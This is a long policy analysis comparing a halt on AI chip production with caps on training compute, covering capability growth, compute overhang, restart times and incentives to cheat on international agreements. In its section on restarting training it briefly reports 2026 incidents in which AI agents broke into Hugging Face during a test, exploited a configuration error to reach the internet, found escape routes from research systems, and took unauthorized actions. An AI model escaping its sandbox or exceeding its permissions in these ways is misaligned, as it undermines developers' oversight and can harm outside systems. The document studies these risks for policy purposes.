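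This would strengthen both pauses, since both stop the largest runs from growing. It would strengthen a FLOP cap sooner, because under a chip halt developers could first give the largest run a bigger share of existing compute. But the largest models in the experiments had only about 29 million weights, so the figures for frontier runs are extrapolations. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and other post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers the same kind of dependence on scale but leaves measuring it to future work.

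### If research needs a growing stock

Whitfill and colleagues go further and assume that compute for experiments is the main thing holding back new methods. They describe algorithmic progress as

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments. A higher β means ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and a higher λ means extra compute helps more. As long as *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually does too. If *E* stops growing, *A* still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

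In this model, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. With human researchers added to the model, the fall is about 45%. Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows around 2028, the model projects that AI able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. METR, the organisation that measures these task lengths, later reported faster growth in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), so these dates are probably too late.

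The equation also shows how much the three-year example depends on the link between chips and methods. The paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. If β is 1, λ is 0.95 and efficiency starts out growing at a rate of threefold a year, then under a chip halt it rises linearly and is 4.3 times as high after three years, instead of 27 times. If developers also quadruple the largest run's share by taking chips from customers, effective compute rises 17-fold.

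Under a FLOP cap, experiments keep growing with the chip stock. Effective compute then rises 13-fold in three years if the stock grows 2.2-fold a year, and 29-fold if it grows 3.3-fold a year.

| | Chip halt with four times the share | FLOP cap at today's largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Methods improve threefold a year regardless, after 3 years | × 108 | × 27 |
| Methods improve threefold a year regardless, after 5 years | × 972 | × 243 |
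| Methods depend on experiment compute, after 3 years | × 17 | × 13 to × 29 |
| Methods depend on experiment compute, after 5 years | × 26 | × 62 to × 281 |

Under a chip halt, developers can move existing chips into the largest run only once, while the extra experiments possible under a FLOP cap keep adding up. So if progress in methods depends on experiment compute, the FLOP cap slows capabilities more at first, but the chip halt slows them more later. With these inputs, the switch happens after about two and a half to three and a half years. Chips already in the pipeline would delay it somewhat.

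Nobody knows which half of the table is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out by estimating how easily researchers can substitute for compute, known as the elasticity of substitution. They used data on hiring and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for missing chips, but if it is near 0, they achieve almost nothing without more compute.

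Their first version uses total research compute and gives 2.58. Their second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to frontier size, and gives a result indistinguishable from zero. The researchers don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute.

If the second version is right, a FLOP cap at today's frontier has a serious weakness. It limits the size of experiments while chip production continues, so after three years developers could run about ten times as many frontier-sized experiments as they can today. A chip halt holds research compute steady, so that number stays about the same once runs stop growing.

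### AI systems as researchers

AI systems that do research would make chip growth under a FLOP cap more dangerous. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its inference compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With the original example's inputs, that number would rise 287-fold in three years under a FLOP cap and 27-fold under a chip halt, unless the company diverted chips from serving customers.

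More chips would also let developers run existing models for longer on each problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost much more to run. Under a chip halt, developers could use longer reasoning more widely only by serving fewer customers or making inference more efficient.

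A chip halt might not prevent very fast progress. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, methods can improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips if AI researchers can replace missing compute and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If researchers and compute have to grow together, the shortage of compute would probably prevent this acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, inference and training as three separate possible bottlenecks, so a company might run out of one while having plenty of another.

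### When each pause is slower

A stop on all capability work slows AI the most if governments can enforce it, because it is the only one of these measures that directly restrains the development of better methods. A FLOP cap far below the frontier has the next largest effect until permitted runs can match existing models, which will probably take several years but may take less than two.

A FLOP cap at today's frontier slows capabilities more than a chip halt in a short pause, because the cap takes effect at once and developers can't get around it by moving chips into the largest run. The cap also slows capabilities more in a long pause if methods improve at about the same rate regardless of how many chips researchers have, or if most gains come from making single runs larger.

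A chip halt slows capabilities more than a training cap in a pause longer than about three years if progress depends on a growing number of experiments or if AI systems do much of the research. A chip halt also has more effect when developers already use most of their chips for training, because they have fewer to move there from other uses.

Governments that don't know which conditions hold could combine a chip halt with a FLOP cap at today's frontier. Not counting chips already in the pipeline, effective compute would then rise 27-fold in three years if methods improved regardless of chips, or 4.3-fold if their improvement depended on compute for experiments.

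## Which pause leaves more unused computing power

A training cap would leave far more unused computing power than a chip halt. Factories would keep making chips that developers could not yet use for larger runs, and all of them would become available at once when the cap ended. Some people who worry about AI oppose a pause because they expect a sudden jump at the end to be more dangerous than steady progress. The size of the jump would depend mostly on how many chips companies bought during the cap, though the danger would depend more on what developers did with them afterwards.

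### What decides the size of an overhang

According to AI Impacts, a cap on training compute leads to faster progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and they can then catch up to where they would have been without it. A permanent cap that nobody could evade would not cause this problem, however many chips accumulated.

AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as they are allowed to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a three-year pause leaves AI three years behind permanently. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between the two but doesn't know where.

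How fully developers would catch up after a pause depends heavily on whether they can make good use of a very large run without working up to it. AI Impacts gives the example of a 10^28 FLOP run, 20 times the size of Grok 4's. It would probably go better if the developer had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier, though nobody knows how much better. New models also bring in revenue, investors, skilled staff and data that help produce the next model. A pause would interrupt this, so a complete catch-up seems unlikely.

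If we count only hardware, a training cap leaves more unused computing power than a chip halt. Chips made during a cap are ready to use the day it ends, whereas after a chip halt, factories still have to make the chips they would have made during the halt.

### The day the pause ends

In the three-year example from the comparison of speeds, the installed stock of chips grows 2.2-fold a year if production continues, so it is 10.6 times as large at the end of a three-year FLOP cap as at the start. A developer that gives its largest run the same share of chips as before can then do a run 10.6 times as large, or 43 times as large if it quadruples the share. If the stock grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has since 2022, an unchanged share would allow a 36-fold increase.

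If training runs are capped at today's frontier, better methods don't add to the jump when the cap is lifted, because developers will already have been using them in permitted runs. But under the low cap in the MIRI draft, without a research ban, methods would improve for three years while every new model remained weaker than the old frontier models. When the cap was lifted, developers could use all the improvements in a large run for the first time, making the jump larger.

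| Three-year pause | Effective compute of the best model just before the end | Effective compute of the first large run afterwards | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP cap at today's largest run | × 27 | × 287 | 10.6-fold |
| FLOP cap of 10^24, without a research ban | × 1 | × 287 | 287-fold |
| Stop on all capability work | × 1 | × 10.6 | 10.6-fold |
| Chip halt, with four times the share for the largest run | × 108 | × 108 | None |
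| Chip halt combined with a FLOP cap at today's largest run | × 27 | × 27 to × 108 | None to fourfold |

The 287-fold jump is probably an overestimate, since some methods that work in small runs would fail in large ones. The low cap still has the largest overhang in the table, because it holds back the most progress while letting research continue. After a stop on all capability work, researchers might also catch up on some methods quickly, because they could have spent three years thinking of ideas and would have ten times as many chips for testing them.

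A chip halt leaves no overhang partly because developers move their existing chips into the largest run while the halt lasts. Adding a FLOP cap can create an overhang if it prevents them from moving those chips until both measures end.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a 10.6-fold increase in training compute would let an AI complete tasks nearly three times as long. Without a pause, developers would have needed about a year and a half to scale up that much, assuming training runs kept growing fivefold a year. Once a cap is lifted, they could do it in a single run of perhaps three months.

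Developers could also run more copies of the resulting model. One reader of the AI Impacts post notes that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computing power to train but only three times as much to run. By that rule, a training run with 10.6 times the computing power would produce a model that takes about 3.3 times as much to run. With 10.6 times the chips, developers could run about 3.3 times as many copies of the new model as they could of the old one.

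### Restarting the factories

After a chip halt ended, the stock of chips would grow slowly at first. If production had stopped at the end of 2025, the world would have had about 23 million H100-equivalents once the chips in the pipeline were running. If factories later returned to their 2025 rate, the first new chips would ship after about 16 weeks, and there would be about 7.5 million of them by the end of the first year. That would increase the stock by about a third, whereas in the example without a pause it more than doubles each year.

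Better designs could speed this up. AI 2027 projected that AI chips would become 1.35 times as powerful each year. At that rate, three years of design work would make each new chip about 2.5 times as powerful, and the stock would grow by nearly 80% in the first year. But few companies would pay to design three generations of chips while production was banned.

Developers might also have money left over from the years when they couldn't buy chips, but they could not immediately turn it into a large stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts OpenAI's compute at more than $15 billion. If the trend at the time continued, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. Saved money would shorten fundraising, but developers would still have to build power plants and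 data centres, unless they had done so during the halt.

One rich developer could still grow quickly by outbidding the others. If OpenAI bought half of the 7.5 million H100-equivalents made in the first year after a halt, it would have more than three times as much computing power as at the end of 2025. Governments worried about a jump would therefore have to watch who bought the first new chips as well as how many were made.

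Even so, developers would find it hard to make up for years of lost chip production. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an online essay from August 2023, prefers a pause on chip factories for this reason. If a large factory opens five years late, nobody can make up the time as they might with software.

### Old and broken chips

Chips also fail, and during a chip halt owners could not replace them. If 5% failed each year, the world would lose 14% of its computing power over a three-year halt. At 10% a year it would lose 27%, and after ten years only about a third of the original stock would still work. These rates are only illustrations, but a long halt could gradually reduce computing power in this way. When production resumed, some of the new chips would only replace broken ones.

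The stock of chips would be fairly new when a production halt began, because roughly two thirds of the computing power at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. Owners would also have a good reason to keep old chips running. They normally retire working chips when newer ones do more with the same electricity, and there would be no newer ones to buy.

Chip failures would hardly reduce the overhang from a training cap. If 10% of chips failed each year and factories made as many as in the original example, the stock after three years would be 9.9 times its starting size instead of 10.6 times. More than half of it would be less than a year old.

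### Whether companies would keep buying chips

All these figures for a training cap assume that factories would keep expanding as they would without one. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* disputes this, arguing that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that advances AI, including chip research, new factories, supporting software and people entering the field. Many of these depend on one another and have to happen in order. On this view, large parts of an overhang would probably take almost as long to use up as the same progress would have taken without a pause.

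It cites the chip shortage at the time as evidence. If manufacturers were cautious about expanding during a boom, they would probably be more cautious after losing their largest customers.

Several readers replied that companies would still need chips for inference, and that current models had not yet reached many industries, such as robotics. One calculated that after a three-year pause the largest developers could do training runs 32,000 times as large. He multiplied a 64-fold gain in hardware by a 64-fold gain in methods and an eightfold rise in spending. His estimate is much too high for a FLOP cap at the frontier. He assumed that a new generation of chips would arrive every year, each four times as good as the last, and he included better methods in the jump even though developers would already be using them.

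The point about inference is stronger. An interview summary by Tom Reed describes a "product overhang", meaning that society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if all training stopped. Companies would presumably buy chips to run those models.

How many chips developers would buy under a cap on training runs depends on the kind of cap. A FLOP limit at today's frontier would hardly reduce demand at first. Final training runs probably take about 5% of OpenAI's compute, and developers could continue them at their present size. Developers would still want more chips to run experiments and serve customers.

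A stop on all capability work would free about half of OpenAI's chips. If demand for inference grew 2.2-fold a year, these chips would cover the growth for more than ten months, and OpenAI would need almost no new ones in that time. It would keep buying as many chips as before only if inference demand grew 4.4-fold in the first year and 21-fold over three years. With 2.2-fold annual growth, its stock of chips would be about 5.3 times as large after three years, so the overhang would be half as big as in the original example. The overhang would be smaller still if chipmakers cancelled factories because of the lost orders.

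Lower prices would bring some of the unused chips back into use. With so many chips free, cloud companies would charge less for them, and customers would probably use AI for tasks that were previously too expensive.

Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that Nvidia also sells chips for video games. Those sales would have given it some protection in earlier years, but by the quarter to October 2026 data centres provided 93% of its revenue. A collapse in AI orders would therefore leave little other revenue to fund its research.

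### Chip shares and orders in autumn 2026

On Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, investors had a chance to judge the effect of a pause. Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, expected no material slowdown in growth.

Orders stayed strong. In October, TSMC forecast sales growth of 61% for the fourth quarter, after 51% in the third, Asianet Newsable reported. ASML and Samsung had also announced strong results. Together with Nvidia's growing supply commitments, this suggests that the calls for a slowdown did not lead chip buyers to cut back.

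It can't show what they would do under an actual cap, because nobody had imposed one. Customers had also probably placed many of that quarter's orders before September. OpenAI had paused some training over the summer, but only briefly. TSMC also sells chips for phones and computers.

The share prices are also hard to interpret. A 3% fall could mean that investors saw an extra one-in-ten chance of Nvidia losing 30% of its value, or an extra three-in-ten chance of it losing 10%. Other news may also have affected the market. An Anthropic employee had resigned the week before with a warning about the risks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not sell shares to the public that year. Investors were probably not thinking only about demand for AI chips, because Intel fell the most and it is not among the four largest designers of those chips.

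OpenAI's decision may matter more to chipmakers in the long run than that day's prices. Developers buy much of their hardware with investors' money. If the prospect of a pause made that money harder to raise, chip orders would later fall, even if existing models had plenty of customers.

### Pauses in other technologies

There is little historical evidence that technologies jump forward after a pause. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a researcher went through several hundred graphs of technological progress from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies of sudden progress. He looked for steady growth, then a pause caused by something external, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because an important input had improved in the meantime.

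The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it did not rise much until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. A jet car first set the record in 1963, and the record then rose very quickly for two years. It did not quite return to its earlier trend, and another pause followed.

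Fibre-optic cables fit the pattern better, because their capacity stopped growing and then caught up completely. But the delay was technical, because the next generation of cables needed three improvements at once, while most earlier ones had needed only one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. Neither case is much evidence of what happens when a government lifts a ban.

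The United States lifted its ban on alcohol in 1933, after 13 years in which industry as a whole became more productive. AI Impacts could not find figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after Prohibition. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which at least does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

Nuclear power is a useful comparison for what to expect when restrictions are loosened. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters think looser rules could cut construction costs about tenfold, to their 1960s level, but they do not expect costs to fall as far as they would have if the earlier trend had continued.

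Interwar navies are a more disputed example. The 1922 Washington treaty largely stopped the construction of new battleships, while aircraft kept improving. After the treaty lapsed, the American fleet grew enormously, by one count almost sixfold in tonnage between 1940 and 1945. But that count mixes warships with supply ships and contains large errors, and most other great powers' fleets had no such jump. The United States was also at war for most of that time and would have built many ships even without the treaty.

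AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than jump. Several of its reasons involve people losing interest in the field. Investors leave when a ban makes success look unlikely, and skilled workers leave more slowly but also take longer to return. Loss of interest seems less of a problem for AI in 2026 than it did in 2023, when AI Impacts published its findings. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter on more than $11.5 billion in revenue. All of that revenue came from models that would remain legal under most training caps.

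The search is also weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests. It found only one case in which growth was faster after an outside cause had stopped progress, but it found few outside pauses at all. Hardly any of the inputs can have improved as fast as AI computing power, which could grow tenfold in three years. AI Impacts notes that fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engines improved regardless of demand from those cars. AI developers buy most AI chips, so the overhang could be smaller than for fast cars if developers stopped buying chips, or much larger if they kept buying them.

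### The danger of a sudden jump

The AI Futures Project calls compute that developers are not using for capabilities "dry tinder", and warns that it could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement collapses. To address this danger, it proposes that the United States and China should be able to destroy each other's new data centres. It worries less about a pause in one country, which could last only about a year before a rival caught up. In the three-year example, one year of a cap would produce a 2.2-fold overhang.

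Some opponents of a pause think most of the danger from AI comes from sudden jumps. Developers learn to control a model by watching and correcting its behavior, then apply what they learned to a slightly stronger one. If the next model is much stronger, that experience may not apply. These critics also expect safety research to stagnate during a pause, because researchers would have only old models to study. AI Impacts similarly holds that a month of safety research is worth more when researchers can study models close to the dangerous ones, and that a jump would leave fewer such months.

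But a jump cancels the benefit of a pause only if it happens very quickly. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* compares the time developers need to use up an overhang with the time the same progress would have taken without a pause. If that progress would have taken only a couple of years, developers would have to use up the overhang within months for safety researchers to lose much, which the essay calls unlikely. It also notes that a pause of several years directly delays any dangerous AI that would otherwise have arrived during those years.

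After a FLOP cap at today's frontier was lifted, one large training run could use most of a tenfold overhang in computing power in about three months. Developers would still lack the experience with larger runs that they missed during the pause, so they might need several attempts. If the new model could do AI research, however, progress might then be much faster than before the pause.

### When a faster restart lowers the risk

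A faster restart might even reduce the total risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes the model laboratory from the comparison of speeds and adds the danger of a permanent loss of human control. Gan divides this danger into two parts:

- **State hazard** comes from having a model of a given strength in use. It adds up with every month the model remains the strongest one.
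- **Step hazard** comes from training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capabilities advance, and the basic model assumes that speed makes no difference.

If the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan's main scenario uses a probability of 75%, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, so *H* is about 1.39. Many researchers would put the risk much lower.

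Now suppose the laboratory stops developing new models for 12 months at the beginning, and that safety researchers learn nothing useful in that time. The laboratory keeps receiving chips throughout. The change in total hazard is then:

**change = length of pause × monthly hazard of the current model − hazard saved by moving faster later**

The first model is fairly safe, with a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so waiting 12 months adds 0.0282 to the total hazard. Compute quadruples meanwhile, so under Gan's square-root rule the laboratory restarts at twice its former speed. When it reaches the most dangerous models, it is still moving about 35% faster than it would have without the pause. By Gan's equations, the remaining development takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the final model arrives only about five months late.

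The laboratory therefore spends less time with each of the dangerous intermediate models. This reduces the hazard by 0.201, while waiting adds only 0.0282, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70%.

A pause reduces risk only if it happens while the current model is relatively safe. It prevents about the same amount of later risk whenever it begins, but waiting adds more risk when the model in use is stronger. A pause that starts after month 12.8 of the 18 increases the overall risk. If every model were equally dangerous, a pause at any time would only lengthen the period of danger.

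The later saving also depends on a growing supply of chips. If the laboratory's compute did not grow during the pause, it would restart at its old speed and save nothing later. The 0.0282 of extra hazard would remain, raising the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 points. Combining a training cap with a chip halt would therefore remove both the overhang and its one benefit in this model.

A chip halt without a training cap would do worse by the same accounting. The laboratory would keep developing stronger models, but more slowly, and would spend longer with each one. Gan's closest example to a chip halt is a rule that cuts the share of compute for capability research from 50% to 7.7%. Development then takes 30 months, and if safety research achieves nothing, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 points. A chip halt would slow the laboratory similarly, though not by the same amount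 at each stage.

These results change if step hazard rises faster than speed. A laboratory that moves twice as fast may test each model less carefully, making each step more dangerous. If monthly step hazard grows with the square of the laboratory's speed, the fast restart adds about 0.29 of step hazard under Gan's equations. This outweighs the benefit of the time saved, and the probability of catastrophe rises to about 78%. The pause would break even if hazard grew with speed to the power of about 1.65.

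Nobody has measured how hazard depends on speed, so we can't tell from the model whether an overhang is dangerous. Gan acknowledges that a more than proportional rise in hazard is what people fear from an overhang, and notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. The two sides disagree mainly about whether developers in a hurry make mistakes they would otherwise avoid. AI companies' agents broke out of tests more than once in 2026, which gives some reason to think that hurried developers do make such mistakes.

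### Spending the extra chips on safety

Developers don't have to use an overhang to move faster. In Gan's preferred policy, the laboratory spends up to a year using all its compute for safety research, then develops models at the original pace, one year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, development needs only an eighth of its chips instead of half, and it can use the rest for safety research or for customers.

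This policy assumes that safety research works. Gan again takes its effectiveness from the AI Futures Project's example, in which a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the laboratory gives every spare chip to safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%, or to 8% if research is about 30% less productive. But customers get no service for 30 months, which few companies would survive. A less disruptive version with seven and a half months of preparation leaves a risk of 8%. Customers then lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years, though about half of what they would have received over the first two.

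Gan also tests the critics' claim that safety research should wait for stronger models. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of development, an immediate 12-month pause is still best. The result changes substantially only if half of what researchers learn early on also becomes useless for later models. The best time to start is then just after month nine, which reduces the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. On these assumptions, the critics are right that later research is more useful, but the difference is small.

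Governments could get some of the same benefit by raising a FLOP cap gradually, as AI Impacts suggests. In the three-year example, the cap would have to rise about 4.8-fold a year to use up the overhang in another three years, because factories would keep adding chips. That is about as fast as the largest training runs have grown since 2020. Regulators who wanted slower growth than before the pause would have to take longer than three years, or limit chip production as well.

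## Which pause is easier to end, and which is easier to break

A training cap is easier for governments to lift than a halt on chip production, since a developer can restart a run within weeks while a factory may need months or years. For much the same reason, a cap is easier for one party to break secretly. It is less clear which pause would be more likely to continue after the reason for it has gone.

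### Restarting training

In 2026 the leading AI companies paused parts of their own training several times. The first pauses came after a July test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked the remaining work item by item, prioritizing safety research.

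OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run did not restart until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). That was between five and six weeks after the company announced the break-in. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

After similar incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and most of this training had resumed by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

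OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found several, including routes to the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

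Developers can restart a paused training run quickly because they still have the chips, the staff and the code. They also save copies of a model's weights during training, so an interrupted run can continue from the last copy. Most of the waiting in 2026 went into making the research systems more secure. Training took more computing power afterwards. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much as the inference it watched.

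These pauses lasted only weeks, though, and the companies kept their engineers busy. After a pause of several years, a developer might have to hire new people and relearn how to manage very large runs, but it would still have the hardware.

The companies may also have restarted too early. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The evaluators may have found some of these before the restart, but a company that pauses alone has a strong reason to hurry.

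Anthropic's next decision shows how strong that reason is. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The company also began waiting 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build its successor, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

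Smaller experiments at Anthropic continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as calling a general halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

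### Restarting a factory

A chip factory can recover from a brief interruption almost as quickly. After an earthquake hit Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours and all of it by the end of the third day.

Chip factories take longer to recover from longer stops. In February 2021, a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, and output did not return to normal until the end of March. That March, a fire damaged a plant in Naka, Japan, where Renesas makes chips for cars. Renesas restarted production after about four weeks and regained its previous capacity after about three months. After the 2011 earthquake, the same plant took almost three months just to restart.

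In all these cases the staff stayed, suppliers were still in business and customers were waiting. During a halt of several years, though, engineers would find other jobs, and some makers of specialised chemicals and parts would close or switch to other products. How much expertise survived would depend on which stages of production governments stopped. If they shut only the memory and packaging lines, engineers in the logic factories would stay in practice.

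Even if a factory were in perfect order when a production halt ended, its first chips would ship after about 16 weeks. Installing them would take another three to six months, and a large training run about three more. Developers would therefore wait between ten and 13 months for the first model trained on new chips, compared with about three months for a larger model after a training cap was lifted.

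A halt caused by a war that destroyed chip factories would be much harder to end, because a decision to resume production would have almost no effect for years. A new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years to build, and replacing many at once would probably take longer, because ASML makes only about 60 EUV machines a year. The engineers who knew how to run the old factories might also have died or fled.

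### Mistakes that governments can't take back

If governments lifted a training cap and then regretted it, they could restore it within days as long as inspectors were still in place. But they could not get rid of a model that someone had trained in the meantime.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates how hard it would be to reverse 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI. He considers it almost impossible to reverse the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, meaning one that could do enormous harm itself or help someone build a model that could. Developers make many copies of a model during ordinary training, and the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Even an honest developer might be unable to prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy. A remaining copy might run on a few chips, even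 if the model needed 10,000 or 100,000 to train.

Barnett also considers better training methods almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn them. He rates the spread of chips as only difficult to reverse. Governments can find chips, buy them back or move them to monitored sites, although he thinks this might no longer work if enough chips spread. So if governments are unsure whether to end a pause, restarting chip production is the safer first step, as long as a training cap stays in force and inspectors track the new chips. The new chips would still add to the overhang.

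A government that refuses inspections or won't punish cheats can change its mind, and Barnett counts both refusals as reversible. Dependence on AI is harder to undo. As businesses, armies and ordinary people rely more on AI, they would lose more from new limits, and investors would have staked more money on further progress. That would make either kind of pause difficult to restore after a lapse of a few years.

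### How quickly cheating pays off

A country that breaks a training cap already owns the chips it needs. At 30% of their rated speed, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do a run of Grok 4's size in less than 12 days. If that stock grew 2.2-fold a year during a three-year cap, it could do such a run in about one day by the end. These times assume that chips in many data centres can work together efficiently, so a real violation would probably take longer. But each year the stock grew, inspectors would have less time to notice a banned run.

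A country that broke a chip halt would wait far longer to benefit than one that broke a training cap. Suppose it restarted factories that could make a tenth as many AI chips as the world made in 2025, or about 90,000 H100-equivalents a month. It would have no finished chips for 16 weeks. It would then need more than two years to make 2.3 million, a tenth of the stock the world would have had if production had stopped at the end of 2025. Other countries would have plenty of time to detect a working factory through inspections or satellite images.

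But a chip halt is hard to break mainly because it forbids only chip production. A country could still train a stronger model on the chips it already has.

### An agreement with a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how long each of two countries would have to react if the other cheated on an agreement to stop all work on AI capabilities. Gan assumes that chip production continues and that one country is six months ahead of the other.

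The country behind, the follower, makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader's methods. As it gets closer to the leader, there is less left to learn. If the leader stands still and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower needs this long to catch up:

**catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ**

Here *G* is the gap in capability between the leader and the follower, on a scale where 0 is an AI that automates coding and 1 is an AI that outperforms top experts. *a* is how much the follower's own research adds each month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. In Gan's example, δ is 10.6%, and this learning accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first. Because the follower learns less from the leader as the gap narrows, it would need 12 months to make up a six-month lag, even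 though its own research speeds up.

The later in the pause a follower starts a secret project, the faster it catches up. Compute doubles every six months, so by the square-root rule from Gan's laboratory model, research capacity doubles every year. Both countries' models and the visible gap between them stay the same during the pause. But a secret project that starts a year into the pause has twice the research capacity, and the follower catches up in 8.61 months. If the project starts after two years, the follower needs only 5.74 months.

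Gan then asks whether each country would rather comply or cheat. Each gets 2.5 points if both comply, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats without being stopped and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. If inspectors find the cheating before the follower has caught up, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing. If they detect cheating at a rate of *m* a month and have *w* months to do so, the chance that they find it in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country does at least as well by complying if:

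**2.5 ≥ 1 × (chance of detection) + 3.2 × (chance of no detection)**

This holds when the chance of detection is at least 32%, so inspectors don't have to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. But at that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. A government that feared a single secret project more than bad incentives would want much closer monitoring.

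When the catch-up time is shorter, inspectors need a higher monthly detection rate to have a 32% chance of detecting cheating within it, and a higher rate costs more. Each country gains 1.5 points from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. Gan sets the cost of monitoring so that a detection rate of about 5.6% a month uses up the entire gain. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of detecting cheating.

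| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Points left after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 4.5% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 6.7% | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, each country would get less from the pause than the one point it gets from racing, so neither would agree to continue. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for the follower to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign.

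The response also has to be quick. If the leader needed one month to restart its programme after finding a cheat, the last possible date would move from month 18.9 to month 14.8. A two-month delay would move it to month 10.9, as would compute doubling every three months instead of every six.

### How far to trust the dates

All these dates follow from assumed inputs. Gan chose the point values and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project. The model shows why a pause might become harder to keep, but governments can't use it to work out how many months they have.

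Other plausible inputs change the result greatly. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement could not begin at the original monitoring cost. If the leader could also gain a decisive advantage by cheating, which would take 12 months at the start and less time as compute grew, the agreement would last only until month 12.4.

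The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the scenario behind the model, racing from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A government that believed this might rather let its rival win than join the race, and the rival could then cheat without fear. When the model includes these risks, the threat becomes believable only after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly. Cooperation at the original monitoring cost is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

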